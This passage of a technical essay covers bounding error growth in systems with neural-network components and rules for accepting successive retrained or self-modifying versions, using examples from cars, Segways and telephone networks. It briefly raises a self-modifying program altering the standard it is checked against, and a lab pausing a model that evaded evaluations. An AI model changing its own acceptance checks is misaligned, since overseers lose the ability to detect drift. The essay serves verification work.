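When λ is below 1, the system is called contracting, and the bound never exceeds η/(1 − λ). That limit is 0.5 here, so an engineer can use 0.5 as the tolerance for runs of any length. When λ = 1, each step adds 0.05 to the bound, and when λ = 1.1, the old errors grow and soon exceed the new ones.

Banach and colleagues derive a one-step equation of this form for their digital controller. If both versions of the controller use the same constants and external signal, λ is about 1 + TA, where T is the length of a time step. With T = 0.1, λ is about 0.9 for A = −1 and 1.1 for A = 1. They add that suitably adjusting the external signal can keep the two versions in agreement.

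Feedback can make that adjustment automatically. Let A = B = 1 and T = 0.1, and let the digital controller add twice the measured difference x_C − x_D to its signal. This correction subtracts 0.2 from λ, which falls from 1.1 to 0.9, so existing errors shrink instead of growing. But the controller has to measure the difference, and if a learned sensor measures it with an error of up to 0.5, the correction adds up to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of new error per step. The long-run bound then rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

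These bounds are for the worst case, in which all the new errors point the same way. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the typical error after 100 steps with λ = 1 would be about 0.3 instead of 5. But a network's errors often repeat. A network that places an obstacle too far away in one image will probably do so in the next, so an engineer needs evidence that errors cancel before relying on it.

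### Errors passed from one part to the next

A component has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between its inputs. An input error of ε can then cause an output error of up to Lε. If the component also adds its own error of up to ε₂, the total is at most Lε + ε₂, and this bounds the input error of the next component.

Suppose the camera's distance estimates are always within 0.5 metres of the truth. Another part of the car calculates the speed of approach by subtracting two successive estimates and dividing by the 0.1 seconds between them. One estimate may be too high and the other too low, so the speed can be wrong by (0.5 + 0.5)/0.1 = 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour. Here L is 20. A tolerance that was good enough for deciding when to brake is useless for calculating speed. Using estimates one second apart reduces the error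 to 1 metre per second, but the result is then the average speed over the past second.

A component that switches at a threshold has no finite L, since an arbitrarily small error near the threshold can change its output completely. Even where L is finite, an engineer has to know it for every part between the network and the outcome that matters. To turn the Segway network's tolerance of 0.085 into a bound on the robot's tilt, the engineer would need L for the rest of the software and λ for the robot's motion.

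### A small failure probability, repeated

Suppose a statistical contract limits the failure probability to δ = 0.1 per cent per image, and the component just meets it. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 images is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

At ten images a second, 1,000 images take 100 seconds. Without assuming that failures are independent, an engineer can use the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. If each image has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the sum for 1,000 images is 100 per cent, so the bound gives no information. The real probability could be as low as 0.1 per cent, if one drive in a thousand fails at every image and the others never fail, or as high as 100 per cent, if every drive fails at exactly one image.

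Clustered failures can make a system safer or less safe, depending on how the rest of the system works. If a single misreading causes an accident, clustering makes accidents rarer. But it makes them more likely for a car that needs to detect a pedestrian in only one of ten images. A contract that allows a 5 per cent miss rate for single images doesn't specify whether the misses are independent. If they are, the car overlooks the pedestrian in all ten images about once in 10 trillion cases. If they come from the pedestrian's unusual clothing, which is the same in every image, the car overlooks the pedestrian in all ten in up to 5 per cent of cases.

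Testers can avoid the problem by making the whole run the unit of the contract. Suppose the aim is a failure probability of at most 1 per cent per hour, with 95 per cent confidence. If the unit is a single image, the union bound requires a δ of 0.01/36,000. Showing this takes about 10.8 million images without a failure, which the camera records in 300 hours. If the unit is a one-hour drive, testers need about 300 drives without a failure, which is also 300 hours. The per-image calculation requires the images to be independent, which successive images never are. The per-drive calculation requires only that the drives be independent, so it gives a sounder result for the same amount of driving. That result covers one-hour drives. For a ten-hour drive, the union bound gives a failure probability of at most 10 per cent, provided each hour resembles the test drives.

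The union bound is more useful across components than across steps, because a car has far fewer components than a run has steps. If each of 20 components has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that at least one fails in that hour is at most 2 per cent.

Some guarantees do not weaken as a run gets longer. Suppose a system enters an exception with probability δ at each normal step and needs m steps to recover. In the long run it spends a share δm/(1 + δm) of its steps in exceptions. With δ = 0.1 per cent and m = 10, this is about 1 per cent. A store that works normally 99 per cent of the time may be good enough for a warehouse. The guarantee is worthless if the exception is a missed stop sign, because recovery comes after the collision.

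### Components that change their own inputs

All these calculations assume that the operating distribution is the same in use as in the tests. A component in a control loop can change that distribution even when the roads and the weather stay the same. The network's estimate determines how the car steers, and therefore where the car goes and which image the network receives next.

In an invented example, a lane-keeping network fails on 0.1 per cent of images taken within half a metre of the lane centre and on 10 per cent of those taken further out. Testers collect images while a person drives, and 1 per cent of them come from further out. The measured failure rate is

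0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.2 per cent

When the network drives, its small errors push the car outwards more often, and 20 per cent of images now come from further out. The failure rate becomes

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 ≈ 2.1 per cent

The contract was correct for the images the testers collected, but the network fails ten times as often when it controls the car. The higher failure rate pushes the car out more often, which in turn raises the failure rate further.

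The most direct remedy is to collect the test data with the component in control, in a simulator or with a safety driver, although a safety driver who takes over early stops the most important images from being recorded. Contracting dynamics also help, because if the steering reduces every deviation strongly enough to keep the car within half a metre of the centre, the network never receives the images on which it performs badly. A bound on λ and η can therefore support a statistical contract by limiting which inputs occur.

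### Closed-loop proofs with learned components

Verifiers can also analyse the whole loop at once. They start with a set of possible states, calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, and repeat this up to a fixed horizon. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, every run from the starting set is safe up to that horizon. This method needs no separate λ or L, but the calculated sets tend to be larger than the true ones. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and the controller outputs −x, their sum is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the two ranges calculates that the sum lies between −1 and 1. Each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before, so the proof can fail over a long horizon even though the system is safe.

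An annual friendly competition shows the kind of problem that researchers set for these tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how the participants applied four tools to 12 systems with neural-network controllers. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged all four tools repeatable. Three of the tasks are:

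| System | Network | Horizon | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 decisions | stay at least 10 + 1.4 × own speed behind a braking car |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers | 20 s, 20 decisions | keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 |
| Simple model of a car | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 s, 50 decisions | reach a small target region |

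These networks receive a few exact numbers, such as speeds and distances, rather than images. The starting sets are also small. In the last task, the starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction, while the target is about 10 units away.

Emergency braking with a camera is much harder to verify. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, a simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle and makes 20 braking decisions a second. A perception network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and a second network, with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, chooses how hard to brake. A learned image generator replaces the camera. The researchers divide the range of starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for the car to stop completely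 because it loses at least 2.53 metres per second every second even without braking.

The researchers compare their results with those of an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025):

| | Grey images, 2025 method | Grey images, 2026 method | Colour images, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a crash | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
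| Hours on a graphics processor | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

Almost all of the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers have not analysed yet. Most of the crashes would happen whatever the networks did. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By this calculation, a crash is unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting conditions.

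Much of the progress came from also working backwards from the crash. The verifier calculates which states could lead to a crash and checks that the car cannot be in any of them partway through the run, so it doesn't have to track a growing set of possible states to the end. This method decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells for grey images. Analysing several steps together, to preserve the connections between them, decided only three.

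These guarantees cover whole runs with learned components in the loop, which a contract for single images cannot do. Their value for a real car depends on how closely the image generator imitates the camera. The generator in the fully decided case produces pixels that typically differ from simulated camera images by 19 per cent of the brightness range, compared with 12 per cent for the colour generator. The colour generator's training images came from drives in which the controller knew the true distance, so they do not reflect how the network's own mistakes would change the car's path. Apart from the car's distance and speed, only the height of the sun varies in the colour version. The proof lets the sun's height change arbitrarily from one image to the next, which is stricter than reality, but does not cover rain or fog.

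More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. In ten hours of computing, the method proved 120 cells safe for a perception network with an average error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger network with an average error of 0.17 metres. An engineer may therefore have to accept a less accurate network to have more cells proved safe.

A guarantee over a fixed time horizon suits a task that ends, such as braking to a halt. Lane keeping can continue indefinitely, so it needs an invariant, as in the unlimited-time proofs in *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification*.

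### Forecasts that long runs could refute

The dispute would be easier to settle if engineers published forecasts for long runs and someone else did the runs. The developers of a lane-keeping system, for example, would use tests of single steps to calculate a bound on the car's deviation, the probability of a failure in a one-hour drive, and the longest recovery from any exception they had listed. An independent team would let the system drive for a minute, ten minutes and an hour at a time, while a second sensor recorded the car's true position. The team would also test the network on images recorded while a person drove, and compare the failure rates to see how far the network had changed its own inputs.

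A deviation above the forecast bound would show that λ or η was wrong. If the car stayed within the bound, but the bound was wider than the road after an hour, the forecast would be correct but of no use. If hour-long drives failed much more often than the single-image tests predicted, buyers should accept only contracts that cover whole runs. The team would need several hundred independent drives of each length, since even 300 one-hour drives without a failure would support no bound on the failure rate tighter than 1 per cent.

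## Can repeated replacements be accepted this way?

A car maker that accepts a neural network for its cameras will soon have to consider a new version, because suppliers retrain their networks on new images. Some programs also modify themselves while in use. After each change, a person or an automatic check has to decide whether the new version may replace the old one. Exact refinement makes this easy, because if each version refines the one before it, the last version also refines the first. Under the looser relations, the twentieth version can be far from the first even if each version is close to the one before it.

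### The predecessor or a fixed specification

Suppose a network sends a motor commands between 0 and 1. A team accepts a new version if its output never differs from the old version's by more than 0.02. Let g₀ be the first version and g₁, g₂, … its successors. For every input x,

|g₂₀(x) − g₀(x)| ≤ |g₁(x) − g₀(x)| + … + |g₂₀(x) − g₁₉(x)| ≤ 20 × 0.02 = 0.4

A command of 0.8 can therefore become 0.4 after twenty replacements, although each of them passed the check.

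The team could instead compare every version with one fixed function f and require |gₖ(x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.02. The deviation from f then stays within 0.02 however many replacements follow. Two neighbouring versions can differ by up to 0.04, since one may be 0.02 too high and the other 0.02 too low.

The limit of 0.04 holds only because f fixes a single output. If the specification allows any command from 0.3 to 0.7, one version may output 0.28 and the next 0.72. Both conform within 0.02, but a driver used to the first version would notice the change immediately. A team that cares about sudden changes can require each new version to be checked against both the specification and its predecessor.

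The drift of 0.4 is a worst case. Independent changes spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02 would largely cancel, leaving a typical drift of about 0.05. But successive versions often move in the same direction. If passengers keep complaining about hard braking, each version may brake a little more gently than the last. The team could keep the total drift below 0.02 by halving the tolerance each time, starting at 0.01. But the tenth version could then change an output by at most 0.00002, so development would practically stop.

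Many learned components have no f to check against. The team could keep the first version as its standard, but that would preserve its mistakes. If the first version places a white lorry at 58 metres instead of 20, a corrected version differs from it by 38 metres and fails the check. A fixed set of images with measured distances is a better standard, though it covers only those images. A program that modifies itself also needs a standard it cannot modify, because if it could change f along with its own behaviour, the check against f would no longer prevent drift.

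### Chains of retrenchments

Developers can also chain retrenchments. Banach and colleagues prove that a retrenchment from version 1 to version 2 and another from version 2 to version 3 combine into a retrenchment from version 1 to version 3. Write N for a normal result, in which G holds again and O relates the outputs. Each retrenchment guarantees N or C, so the two together guarantee

(N₁ ∨ C₁) ∧ (N₂ ∨ C₂)

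Multiplying this out gives four combinations. The combination N₁ ∧ N₂ is the normal result of the whole chain, and the other three form its concession:

(N₁ ∧ C₂) ∨ (C₁ ∧ N₂) ∨ (C₁ ∧ C₂)

The full formula also requires that a single result of version 2 satisfy both halves of a combination. A chain of n retrenchments has 2ⁿ − 1 exceptional combinations, because each step can be normal or exceptional and only one combination is normal throughout. That makes seven for three retrenchments and 1,048,575 for twenty.

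The within relations also accumulate. The combined comparison covers only situations that satisfy every step's P. If each of twenty retrenchments excludes a different 2 per cent of situations, the combined comparison does not cover 40 per cent of situations.

In *Retrenching partial requirements into system definitions*, Banach and Poppleton (2003) had upgrades to installed systems in mind and used a much simplified telephone network as their example. In the basic version, a caller who dials a busy phone gets the reply NO and no connection. One upgrade adds call forwarding, which connects the caller to another number if the owner of the busy phone has registered one and it is free. A second upgrade adds call holding, which asks the caller to wait. Neither upgrade refines the basic version, because each responds differently to the same call. The upgrades also conflict when the owner of a busy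 phone has registered for both, so the designers have to decide which takes priority.

The final system can be reached by adding either forwarding or holding first. Banach and Poppleton combined the retrenchments along each route and compared the results with a single retrenchment from the basic system to the final one. Both combined retrenchments permitted more than the single one. They call the combined result a safe overestimate because it still allows everything the new system does. But an overestimate is a weakness for someone deciding whether to accept an upgrade, because a worse system could satisfy it too.

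Many of the extra combinations can never occur, and designers can eliminate these by adding facts to O and C that make them contradictory. The telephone study derives two stronger rules for combining retrenchments. The first is still too weak for the telephone network, but the second suits it better. *Stronger compositions for retrenchments* (Banach and Jeske, 2010) defines "tidy", "neat" and "fastidious" retrenchments, which produce fewer "junk" cases.

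These stronger rules are harder to make associative. A rule is associative if combining steps 1 and 2 first and then adding step 3 gives the same result as combining steps 2 and 3 first, as it does with the simple rule. If a rule isn't associative, two auditors who group the same twenty upgrades differently can get different descriptions of what has changed since the first version.

Another technique from Banach and colleagues is to divide an operation into parts. For the queue, a developer can treat put on a queue with room and put on a full queue as separate operations, and only the second needs a concession. Exact refinements in the chain also reduce the number of combinations, because a refinement's concession is false and every combination that contains it disappears. If seventeen of twenty replacements are refinements and three are retrenchments, seven exceptional combinations remain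 instead of more than a million.

Even a short chain of retrenchments is no basis for accepting a new version unless someone has fixed the relations beforehand. Banach and colleagues concede that a default retrenchment exists between more or less any two systems, so requiring only that the new version retrench the old one rules out almost nothing. A team could instead avoid the chain by writing one P, O and C for all future versions and retrenching each version directly from the original specification. The Tower Pattern can carry such a retrenchment through several levels of a design. But two versions can satisfy the same concession, C, in different ways. If C requires only that a full queue report FULL, one version may keep the ten stored numbers and the next may delete them.

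### Twenty tests at 95 per cent confidence

Statistical acceptance has no tolerance to add up, but the chances of a wrong verdict add up instead. Suppose a supplier submits twenty versions that each fail slightly more often than the contract allows, and the team tests each with 95 per cent confidence on fresh inputs. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

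1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

To limit this chance to 5 per cent, the team can divide it equally, so that each test has a β of 0.25 per cent. By the zero-failure bound, the number of clean tests per version then doubles from ln(20)/δ to ln(400)/δ, because 400 is the square of 20. For a failure probability δ of 0.1 per cent, each version needs about 6,000 clean tests instead of 3,000.

An equal division works only if the team knows how many versions there will be. Otherwise, the team can give the k-th version a β of 0.05/(k(k+1)). These shares never add up to more than 0.05, even for an endless series. With the same δ, the first version then needs about 3,700 clean tests, the hundredth 12,200 and the thousandth 16,800. The number of tests per version grows slowly, so retraining can continue for a long time under this rule.

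The team must count every version submitted, including those it rejects. A supplier whose versions all slightly miss the requirement can keep retraining until one passes. With 95 per cent confidence in each test, this takes twenty attempts on average, and every version that reaches customers should have failed.

Reusing the test inputs causes a different error. If developers see which of the 3,000 signs their network misread, they can train the next version on those signs. That version may then pass without having improved on any other sign. A program that had only memorised the 3,000 answers would pass every time, but it could not read other signs on the road.

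The team can still reuse the inputs if it keeps them secret and announces only "pass" or "fail". After k verdicts, the developers have seen one of 2ᵏ possible sequences. If their decisions depend on the test inputs only through these verdicts, at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 different versions could appear in a series of twenty. Dividing the 5 per cent among all of them requires about 16,900 clean tests on one secret set, whereas twenty fresh sets of 6,000 would take 120,000 inputs. If someone leaks even one misread sign, the count of possible versions no longer holds and the saving is lost.

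Even fresh inputs help only if the tests can detect the right failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed, and built new evaluations before restoring limited access. In August 2026 OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run to gather evidence from smaller ones. Such evidence could support a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

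### Correct wherever the old version was

Relative correctness avoids accumulation altogether. For programs with one output per input, a new version is at least as correct as the old one if its competence domain (the inputs on which it does what the specification R requires) includes the old version's. Diallo and colleagues point out that the two versions need not give the same answers, because R may allow several correct outputs for the same input.

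The relation is transitive. If version 2 is right wherever version 1 was, and version 3 is right wherever version 2 was, then version 3 is right wherever version 1 was. A team can therefore compare each version only with its predecessor, and after twenty replacements the twenty-first version is still right wherever the first was.

In *Programming Without Refinement* (2018), Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues build whole programs this way. One example program must count the letters, digits and other symbols in a text. The first version counts only capital letters, so it is correct for texts that contain nothing else. The second adds lowercase letters, the third adds digits, and the fourth adds all other symbols and is fully correct. Every version can run, and each correctly handles all the texts that the previous one did. A team can stop early, once a version is reliable enough.

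A more-correct program is at least as reliable under every operating distribution, so the team doesn't need to know which roads the customers drive on, as it would with a statistical contract.

Relative correctness still protects less than refinement does. Diallo and colleagues prove that a program refines another exactly when it is more-correct for every possible specification. For example, a specification might require only that y be added to x. The old program adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y until y is zero, while the new one computes x + y directly. The new program is more-correct because it also works when y is negative, whereas the old program then never stops. But it does not refine the old program, which leaves y at zero whenever it stops. If another part of the system relied on that zero, the replacement would break it, even though the specification didn't require y to end at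 zero.

For programs with several possible outputs, the definition depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how often each occurs, which is a weakness for language models. An input belongs to the competence domain if at least one possible output is right. The new program must have a competence domain at least as large and, on the old domain, must not produce any wrong output that the old program could not. Suppose the old version answers a question correctly 99 times in 100 and the new version only once in 100, and both give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Under the definition, the two versions are equally correct on that question. A definition suited to language models would have to compare the probability of a right answer for each input.

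### Answers that retraining breaks

Retrained networks usually fail the test of relative correctness, even when their accuracy rises. Let b be the share of inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and r the share that the new version repaired. Then

new accuracy = old accuracy − b + r

The change in accuracy measures only the difference between r, the share of answers repaired, and b, the share broken. If accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent, the new version may have repaired 2 per cent of the answers and broken none, or repaired 10 per cent and broken 8. If the errors of the two versions were independent, b would be 0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2 per cent.

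A programmer who extends the counting program adds a branch for digits and leaves the branch for capital letters alone. Training a network adjusts weights that many inputs share, so a correction for snow-covered signs can also change the answer for a faded sign in summer. Ordinary training does not require previously correct answers to stay correct.

In ContractBench, compliance fell from 71 to 49 per cent between two GPT versions, then rose to 75 per cent with the next. If all three versions faced the same tasks, the first replacement broke at least 22 per cent of them. The second repaired at least 26 per cent, but the compliance figures alone cannot rule out that it also broke up to 25 per cent.

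Testers can measure b directly by running both versions on the same inputs. They need to judge only the inputs on which the versions disagree, because identical answers are both right or both wrong. If the versions disagree on 2 per cent of 3,000 signs, the testers must check 60 photographs. If none of these is newly broken, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that b is at most 0.1 per cent, provided the signs were independent draws from the operating distribution.

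If b, the share of its predecessor's correct answers that a version may get wrong, is even slightly above zero, errors can accumulate again. With b at 0.1 per cent, the last of twenty successive versions may get up to 2 per cent of the original correct answers wrong. The bound on b also depends on the operating distribution again. If only a few answers must never become wrong, a team can list those inputs and require every version to answer them all correctly, which gives exact relative correctness only for the listed inputs.

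Keeping the old network available doesn't solve the problem either. A program could use the old network wherever it was right and the new one elsewhere only if there were a formula for where the old network was right, and nobody has one.

### Proving that two networks agree

Proofs about learned components face the obstacle that nobody can write a formula over pixels for "a stop sign". Comparing two networks avoids this because both are already formulas. An engineer can state exactly what it means for a new network's output to stay within ε of the old one's for every possible input, without defining the task. This condition suits compression, where developers want a smaller network with the same behaviour.

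The Segway network is small enough to show how such a proof works. Its five numbers have up to six digits. Rounding them all to two decimal places gives

h′ = max(0, 1.23·error + 0.13·difference + 0.13)

output′ = max(0, 0.74·h′ − 0.11)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the output changes most when both inputs are 1, by about 0.0067. Rounding to one decimal place changes the output by up to 0.12. The York researchers proved that the original network is within about 0.085 of the exact controller, so the first compressed version is within 0.092 of it. Comparing that version directly with the controller might give a smaller figure, since the two errors may partly cancel.

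Analysing the two networks separately shows only that each output lies between 0 and about 1, so the outputs could differ by about 1. Following the difference from node to node gives a tighter bound. The rounded h′ exceeds h by between 0.0017 and 0.0062, and h lies between 0.125 and 1.487. Carrying these ranges through the second formula shows that the output changes by at most 0.0079, close to the true maximum of 0.0067.

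Specialised tools do this for larger networks. ReluDiff, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang presented in 2020, compares a network with a copy whose weights have 16 bits instead of 32. It proved many more such properties than verifiers designed for single networks, and was far faster. VeryDiff, a later tool by Teuber and colleagues, also handles pruned networks, in which developers have removed some weights and retrained the rest. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions for CERN, its median speed was more than 300 times that of a leading general verifier.

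If replacing a classifier network changes no score by more than ε, a label can change only where the old network chose it by a margin of 2ε or less. VeryDiff uses a similar idea to prove that the old and new networks give the same label wherever the old one is sufficiently confident.

Equivalence proofs are useful for compressing or converting a network that a team has already accepted. They don't suit a version meant to correct mistakes, because an equivalent network keeps the old one's wrong labels. A team that compresses or converts a network repeatedly still needs to compare the result with the accepted original occasionally, because the tolerances add up.

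### Replaying a series of versions

A company could compare these acceptance rules on archived versions without releasing anything. It would need twenty successive versions of a network that replaces a known controller, so that f is fixed. Independent testers would apply each rule separately to the versions in order. The first rule would require a version to deviate by at most 0.02 from the last accepted version, and the second would require it to deviate by at most 0.02 from f. The third would require it to pass a statistical test on fresh inputs, and the fourth would require it to give no newly wrong outputs on a shared set of inputs. For the last two rules, an output would count as right if it lay within 0.02 of f. The testers would fix all the numbers before seeing any version.

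For each rule, they would record how far the last accepted version was from f, how many of the first version's correct answers it got wrong, and how many better versions the rule had rejected. If checking each version against its predecessor led to a drift of about 0.05, the changes would largely have cancelled out, and an occasional comparison with f might be enough. A drift near 0.4 would show that the changes had added up and that every version needs to be checked against f.

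Developers who know the rule may behave differently from those who produced the archive. The testers should run a second series in which a team tries to move the outputs as far as possible while passing every check. They could also repeat the replay with sign readers, asking people to judge the disagreements because sign readers have no f. If nearly every retrained sign reader failed the rule against newly broken answers, including those that misread far fewer signs, developers would have to specify how many newly broken answers they accept and in which situations.
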